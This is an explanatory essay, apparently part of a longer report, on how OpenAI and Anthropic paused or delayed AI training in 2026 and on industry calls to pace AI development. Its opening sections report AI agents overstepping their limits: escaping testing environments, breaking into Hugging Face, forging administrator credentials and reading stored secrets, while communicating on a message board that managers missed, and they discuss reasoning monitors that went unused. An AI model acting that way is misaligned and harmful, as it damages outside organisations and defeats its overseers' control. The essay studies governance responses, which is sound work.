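| Late September | A newer model got past the new safeguards | OpenAI paused training again and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |

### Warnings before the break-in

Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The *New York Times* reported this exchange on September 29, in an article that Business Standard also ran as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The two employees, who spoke anonymously, said the company added no safeguards in response. Some staff had already raised security concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security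 lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company took every security report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns, but recognised that it had to move faster. His reply appears in a Chinese account of the *Times* article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). According to the same account, when outside researchers demonstrated a way into the company's systems in July, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called the lengths they had gone to pitiful. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

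The signs in May and June reached people lower in the company. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. A critical commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, interprets the same events as a team seeing what the agents were doing and choosing not to interfere, halt the work or tell anyone senior. OpenAI's wording fits either a choice or an oversight. But there was clearly a decision on June 27, when on-call staff looked into the alert and concluded that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

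This is Thompson's problem of many hands inside one company. Executives with the authority to stop every test had dismissed a general worry, while staff who saw specific signs dealt with them one at a time. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and wrote "should have" in its blog post of the same day.

The company also took about a week to discover what its agents had done. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that on July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced an intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted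 security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI first halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, earning rewards for success.) Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and product work continued. In a post copied by traeai, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the pause would affect only "further-out releases".

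News reports disagree about the timing. According to Axios, Altman said in July that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. If he meant the two-week pause, it was over before the company described it on August 18. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI "is pausing" some work, which was true only of the work still on hold. A September Axios article dated the break-in itself to August.

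An outside investigation confirms that the break-in took place in July, but it cannot establish the dates of the pause. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation* (2026), OpenAI set the period in scope as July 7 to 13, but Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives it as June 26 to July 13. Both periods ended six days before the alert that exposed the agents, and the investigators were studying the agents' behaviour, not the managers', so OpenAI is the public's only source for how long the pause lasted.

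Neither August statement names the person who ordered the pause. No law seems to have required it, and a White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### The Preparedness team

OpenAI delayed Astra under its Preparedness Framework, its own rules on dangerous capabilities, which have two risk levels, High and Critical. In July, OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High for cybersecurity. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports that after the break-in, outside experts asked how a model that did such things could fall short of Critical. OpenAI provisionally applied the Critical label on August 7, but to Astra, which it said had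 played no part in the Hugging Face attack. However, another model from Astra's family had forged administrator credentials inside OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

The *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, and divided the work among other teams. The company called the change streamlining, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). On August 18, OpenAI denied disbanding the team, saying it still existed and had strong leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026).

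Both accounts could describe the same reorganisation. Accountability depends on whether one identifiable group still judged the overall risk and could be blamed for getting it wrong, and the denial leaves that unclear. OpenAI had already broken up another group, the seven-person mission alignment team, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. By mid-August, that team's former leader, Joshua Achiam, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had both left the company.

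### Starting again

On August 26, OpenAI said that some research was "slowly resuming" and that its largest planned run was still waiting for more evidence of alignment. It set no date for that run and did not say how much evidence would be enough. Eight days later it released GPT-6 Astra, which it had trained on more than 100,000 processors in its largest training run to date, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On September 8, the company announced that a more powerful, unreleased model had proved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. The pause had delayed some work, but OpenAI's most advanced research was still moving quickly.

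In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and a review found earlier cases that nobody had noticed. The company again paused training of its most advanced models, according to 凤凰网. This time, its researchers' concerns also stopped a release. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

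OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling confidential information, according to *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026). Whether or not the dismissals were justified, a company that relies on its staff to notice danger has reason to worry if they become afraid to speak up.

### Who can stop a training run

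The on-call staff in June could have stopped an evaluation. OpenAI has since made stopping the default for the most serious alerts. Its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company ultimately wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown. It has also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were not fully clear.

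Executives make the larger decisions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Stuckey made many of the everyday decisions about security, while Altman was not deeply involved, employees told the *Times*. Brockman also had a say in commercial decisions. In August, he told the chief revenue officer that her time at the company was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of directors oversees them. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

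In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. In negotiations before the reorganisation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment that directors would put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' profits on safety and security questions. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model.

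That power was poorly suited to the events of July, because the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The Foundation was also not fully independent of the business it was supposed to oversee. When the new structure began, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, sat on both boards. Neither August statement mentions the directors or their committee.

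### The charter and the failed dismissal

OpenAI made its most ambitious promise to stop in its 2018 charter. It said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter is a statement of principles and names no one to judge whether a rival qualifies.

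OpenAI did not invoke this promise in either August statement, and it could easily have argued that the promise did not apply. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models and came meaningfully close to AGI. If OpenAI was in the lead, it had nobody to step aside for. Any developer that believes it is ahead of its rivals, or more careful than they are, can make the same argument.

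Directors have tried to overrule OpenAI's leadership before. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that then controlled the company dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman had his job back within five days, and three of the four directors who voted him out lost their seats. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it could not run the company without its staff and its main investor.

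One of those directors, Helen Toner, called the August 2026 pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left without it. Employees had no formal vote in 2023 or 2026, but the company depended on them both times. That dependence gives them some power over a chief executive, though they may use it to protect the company's leaders as well as restrain them.

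Others wanted an outside authority to impose consequences. In the post *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus called for OpenAI to replace its management and for the board to be held liable if it did nothing. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. These officials can demand explanations from OpenAI, but mostly after something has gone wrong.

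### What rivals did

Anthropic did not join the pause. Four days before OpenAI's August 18 announcement, it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. By then, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Employees across the industry had signed a joint letter in favour of slowing down, but Anthropic did not announce its own training delay until the end of November.

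OpenAI's decision therefore bound only OpenAI, and for a short time. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm can lead its competitors to slow down by convincingly committing to slow down itself. OpenAI's decision is a weak test of this idea because the company made no lasting commitment. Its rivals had little reason to expect more than a brief delay, and outsiders could not verify even the delay.

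OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to stop. The agents had gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm slows down alone when the danger to itself is great enough, even if its rival keeps racing. The pause is consistent with that, so we can't infer much from it about whether OpenAI would let rivals gain on it mainly to protect other people.

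It is also unclear whether OpenAI gave up much. Experts put the computing cost of investigating the break-in at between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The delays and extra security work cost more, and the new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the activity it covers. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that by late September the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Altman said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

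Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, blamed the incidents partly on OpenAI's poor safeguards and careless training, but thought other AI companies were hardly better. If he is right, even a much longer pause at OpenAI would have left similar dangers at its competitors.

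## Anthropic's promises to slow down alone

OpenAI stopped part of its training only after its agents had broken into other companies. Three years earlier, Anthropic had promised to stop before anything went wrong, whatever its rivals were doing. It withdrew that promise in February 2026 but still delayed a training run in November.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) introduced AI Safety Levels in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on September 19, 2023. The levels were loosely based on those that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs, and each set out the safeguards needed for models with certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, for models with early signs of dangerous capabilities. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being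 able to copy itself and survive without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to implement the matching safeguards. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls this perhaps the most notable feature of the company's policy.

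The company would test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It aimed to have the tests give a warning about sixfold short of the dangerous level, so that a model could not pass one test and reach that level before the next. If a test gave a warning, Anthropic would respond as follows:

1. If the next level's safeguards were ready, it would activate them and continue training.
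2. If they were not ready, it would pause and study how dangerous the model was.
3. If the test turned out to be too cautious, it would write a better one, update the policy and resume.
4. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and built its security measures.
5. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock away its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them.

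Anthropic's restrictions applied almost regardless of what its rivals did. The fact that other companies' models already posed a risk, it wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." The one exception was an extreme emergency, in which someone like a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions substantially, after consulting governments. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

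In the payoff tables, this amounts to a promise to pace even if a rival races, and to accept the resulting payoff of 0.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic relaxed some details in October 2024. It replaced the fixed tests with a broader judgement about how close a model was to danger, dropped the sixfold margin and allowed up to six months between full assessments instead of three. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025, still included the main promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

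The company rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this the policy's most significant update yet. The table compares the original with the July 8, 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| | September 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Anthropic must pause training or delay release | Anthropic must delay only in certain situations, and would "strongly consider" it in others |
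| Rivals' models | Do not make a risk acceptable | Can help justify going ahead, if the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve |
| Rivals' conduct | Matters only in an extreme emergency | Determines whether Anthropic must delay |
| Test of safety | Listed safeguards for each level | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Money for a pause | Anthropic plans its finances for one | No such promise |

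Anthropic must now delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. This means a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that comes with a doubling of the pace of AI progress, probably because AI is doing the research. In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match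 it, but not to delay.

The promise to slow down when ahead resembles the strategy of the leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which keeps to the safety threshold until its rival catches up. Matching careful rivals, the other promise, is what a player in an assurance problem should do. But neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is what people in the race complain about most. Amodei has written that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a lasting lead, and one careless competitor is enough to release it from matching the others.

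Anthropic also decides whether it has a highly capable model. In July it specified that progress at a constant rate does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI's help. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. It is up to Anthropic to judge whether that speedup amounts to a doubling.

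### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective-action problem. The danger depends on what all developers do, and Anthropic argues that if one stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

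In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) adds two practical difficulties. First, it could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Second, a single company might be unable to build the safeguards that later levels required. RAND had concluded that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

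These difficulties are real, but only the argument about rivals gives a reason to continue, and it depends on a prediction that the world would be less safe without Anthropic among the leaders. A company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous could pause until it finds out, as the 2023 procedure required. It could also stop if it cannot build a safeguard alone, which is the case the original promise was meant for.

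An executive told *Time* more bluntly that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member defended the new flexibility as an alternative to the company tying itself to the mast, like Odysseus, so that it could not change course. That phrase annoyed some people who had relied on the old policy. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them to a mast, and had invited him to hold the company to it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

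Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the board could do so after consulting the Trust. But a promise to stop under pressure has little value if the company can withdraw it when the pressure builds. Rivals deciding whether to trust Anthropic's restraint had reason to lower their estimate of it, the *p* in the earlier example.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's reason for taking part in the race is that it can improve how the others behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "race to the top", meaning that Anthropic shows responsible practices are possible and makes competitors want to adopt them, not that it builds safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Rivals can copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its detailed risk analyses help the public judge the whole industry. Good practices also attract talented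 staff, so other companies have to adopt those practices too. Amodei asks new employees who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

He also acknowledges that a company that leads the field can pull the others up more forcefully, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He writes that Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years, imperfectly but well enough that its record validates the strategy.

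The best evidence for him is what happened after the 2023 policy. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies later introduced filters like the ones Anthropic built for level 3 to block bioweapons requests. California, New York and the European Union then began requiring large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

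Anthropic was not the only influence, however. Its 2023 policy credits the basic idea to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI models, and mentions proposals that governments were already developing. That autumn, the British government was urging companies to adopt such policies. OpenAI and Google might well have written something similar without Anthropic's example, though probably not as quickly.

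The practices that spread, such as publishing a framework or filtering models' answers, also don't require a company to give up much speed. By its own account, Anthropic had less success with its more ambitious hope that crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together. OpenAI paused in August after a break-in, three months before Anthropic's own delay, so if either company set an example of stopping, it was OpenAI. Anthropic may also have set an example by withdrawing its promise, since *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot.

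Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that it draws others into both. In his view this is a bad trade, because even Anthropic's safety practices are far from adequate. He also points to a footnote in which Amodei concedes that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, the only benefit of leading is the extra influence it gives Anthropic over others' safety practices, which has to be weighed against all the speed it adds to the race to superintelligence, and nobody has measured either effect.

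A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) defended Anthropic, using invented numbers to argue that it should not stop alone. The commenter supposed that things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60 percent if anyone else does. The conclusion follows from those numbers, but a company is poorly placed to judge whether it would do better than its rivals. If OpenAI's leaders believed the same numbers with the names swapped, each company would keep racing to protect the world from the other.

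### Evaluators, a delay and a waiting period

Anthropic made new promises in the autumn of 2026. In September, the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a three-step plan that included the earliest of them. Anthropic would give embedded evaluators employee-like access without waiting for other companies to do the same. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. By the end of November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators and that an accord announced by the White House recommended similar steps for the whole industry. This is some evidence for the race to the top, though a recommendation doesn't show that other companies have adopted the steps.

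Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut.

The lack of penalties matters less if the race is an assurance problem, because inspection without fines can then be enough. Either way, evaluators at one company can't tell that company what the others are doing.

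On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that work on capabilities to alignment and related projects. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) says the company would extend the delay if it was still not satisfied in January.

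Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell that this was a real sacrifice. Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and already planned to use its computers for later stages of training, which would make the gap part of its normal cycle. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. That is plausible, but outsiders still have only the company's word for when the run would otherwise have started. An embedded evaluator who had seen the original schedule could check whether Anthropic had delayed the run.

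Anthropic's last step was to promise, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable AI. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, and it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) had described how an outsider could check such a rule. The developer sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and the waiting period begins when the auditor receives it. If the developer then changed the model, the fingerprint would no longer match.

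### Why six weeks became two or three days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The day after his essay appeared, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The main reason is that Anthropic delayed only one training run. Its staff can still look for better training methods, run smaller experiments and improve existing models. Better methods accumulate while the large run is on hold, an effect that annawang calls an algorithmic overhang. When pretraining starts in January, Anthropic can use everything it has learned since November, so the resulting model should be better than the one it would have started training in November.

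The delay still slows research, because AI systems now help to do it. If the new model arrives six weeks late, researchers spend those six weeks with an older assistant. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that a similar handicap under a waiting period slows research only a little, because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. If, for illustration, the older assistant makes research 5 percent slower, researchers lose about two days of progress over the 42 days. At 7 percent, they lose about three.

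The estimate therefore assumes that research continues during the delay, and that the arrival of dangerous capabilities depends mainly on that research rather than on when one large run starts. A complete halt to research would push their arrival back much further. Transferring more than 100 employees might do the same, if they were important to the work they left. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the delay. The figure is also a median, so half of the simulated outcomes show a larger effect.

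The 14-day wait looks more important in the same kind of modelling, even though it is shorter, because it applies to every new frontier model. Each wait delays the model's use in developing the next one, and the delays add up.

| Step | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
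| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figure does not independently confirm Lifland's. The project also favours a much longer slowdown. In July it called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That is a reason to check the project's assumptions, but the main assumption, that research continued, matches what Anthropic announced.

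Amodei's description and Lifland's estimate can both be right, because they concern different things. Anthropic could lose customers by releasing a model six weeks late, even if the model is better when it arrives. Everyone else gains a few days, plus any progress the company makes on security and alignment in the meantime, which the estimate leaves out. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, but nothing Anthropic has done alone has provided close to that much time.

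### Who can hold Anthropic to its word

The November steps are voluntary, and Amodei wrote only that he hoped to formalise them over time. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who carries out the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public purpose rather than its investors.

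The Trust has gained some power over the policy since February. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its rivals are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. Since April, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a report, and it must approve the reviewers. Otherwise, the Trust depends mostly on what the company tells it. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

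The Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust therefore has the strongest formal means of enforcing a promise. It could elect directors who would refuse to weaken the policy, or who would replace a chief executive who broke it. OpenAI's directors had a similar legal power in 2023, but their decision to fire Altman did not last because staff and a major investor sided with him. Anthropic's Trust would also have to decide what counted as a breach. This would have been easier under the 2023 policy, which described when the company had to stop. Under the present policy, the Trust would often have to question the company's judgement about its rivals.

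Employees may be better placed to notice a broken promise, and they can expose it, but they have no power to correct it. Anthropic must give at least 200 of them each risk report without redactions. Staff can also report violations anonymously, and Anthropic has promised not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

Public shareholders cannot choose most of the directors, because the Trust does. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that they bought their shares in the largest public offering on record, which raised $81 billion and began trading on November 19. The Trust's hold on the board helps protect Anthropic from investors who might want it to race, but it also makes it harder for investors to insist on more caution. Shareholders can still sell, and a falling share price would make it harder to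 raise money and keep staff. But the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day the delay was announced, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading shows little about what investors would accept, especially if a delay cost the company months of revenue.

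## The 2026 call to slow down together

OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay applied only to the companies that chose them. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of both companies and several rivals published "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement about how every developer might slow down at once. In September, leaders of four of the largest developers said they agreed with the idea.

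### What the employees asked for

The signers wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

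The signers wanted to be able to slow down later, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". People who disagreed about almost everything else could sign on those terms. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that developers would design the mechanisms for slowing down themselves before the government stepped in. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated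 slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

The list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, when *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied it on the day it appeared. Mowshowitz reported 1,224 a day later, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reported 1,324 by August 2. Nearly half of the early signers worked at Anthropic. A tally that Mowshowitz quotes, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, suggests that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google.

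Those were small minorities, but they included many of the people who run the research. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in protest six weeks later, also signed. SpaceX's AI division was notably absent.

OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, and was the first frontier developer to do so, according to Axios. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's language, but the company endorsed it cautiously, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". That summer OpenAI also signed an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Microsoft organised the letter, dated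 July 24, and Willison lists OpenAI among the later of its 235 corporate signers. A company can consistently support both the statement and the letter, but a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so any system for pacing AI would have to deal with open-weight models before their release.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the signers had been far too mild. He objected that "address emerging risks" could mean either dealing with agents that hack other companies or preventing the end of humanity, and that readers would probably think of the first. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and justified by the signatures it brought. But a signature on such a broad request is weak evidence that the signer would accept any particular limit.

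### The pause letter of 2023

An earlier appeal was much more specific. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk, but leaders of AI companies otherwise did not, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. The leading developers kept training new models, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

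That May, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did sign a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as TIME reported. It proposed no restrictions. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories. The 2026 statement fell between these appeals because it named an action for governments but required nothing of the companies.

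Amodei still thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. He wrote that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas researchers can learn plenty from current models. That is a good reason to have postponed alignment research, but a weaker one to have postponed work on coordination, which takes years and can be studied without a dangerous model. Three years later, the employees wrote in their statement that the world still lacked the tools for coordination.

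### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked companies that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He therefore argued that companies should slow down enough to align and safeguard their models and let outsiders confirm that they had done so, but that they need not stop training. His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order.

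| Step | Who would decide | Whom it would bind | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company, unless governments make it compulsory | That company | Employee-like access for the evaluators |
| Coordination among democracies | Companies, with government support | Frontier developers in democratic countries | Legal permission for rivals to coordinate |
| Global coordination | Governments, including authoritarian ones | Developers in the countries that agree | Ways to verify compliance |

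Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In the second step, companies would agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wanted government support for this partly because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

Amodei divided the third step into several possible agreements, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists from easiest to hardest. The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going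 from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

The second step can achieve only a limited amount without the third. In a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei warned that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies lead China's. With a six-month lead, American developers could spend six months on safety once, but would then have to speed up again unless Chinese developers slowed down too. The leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model is in the same position once its rival catches up. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for would therefore require either a lead of that length or China's cooperation.

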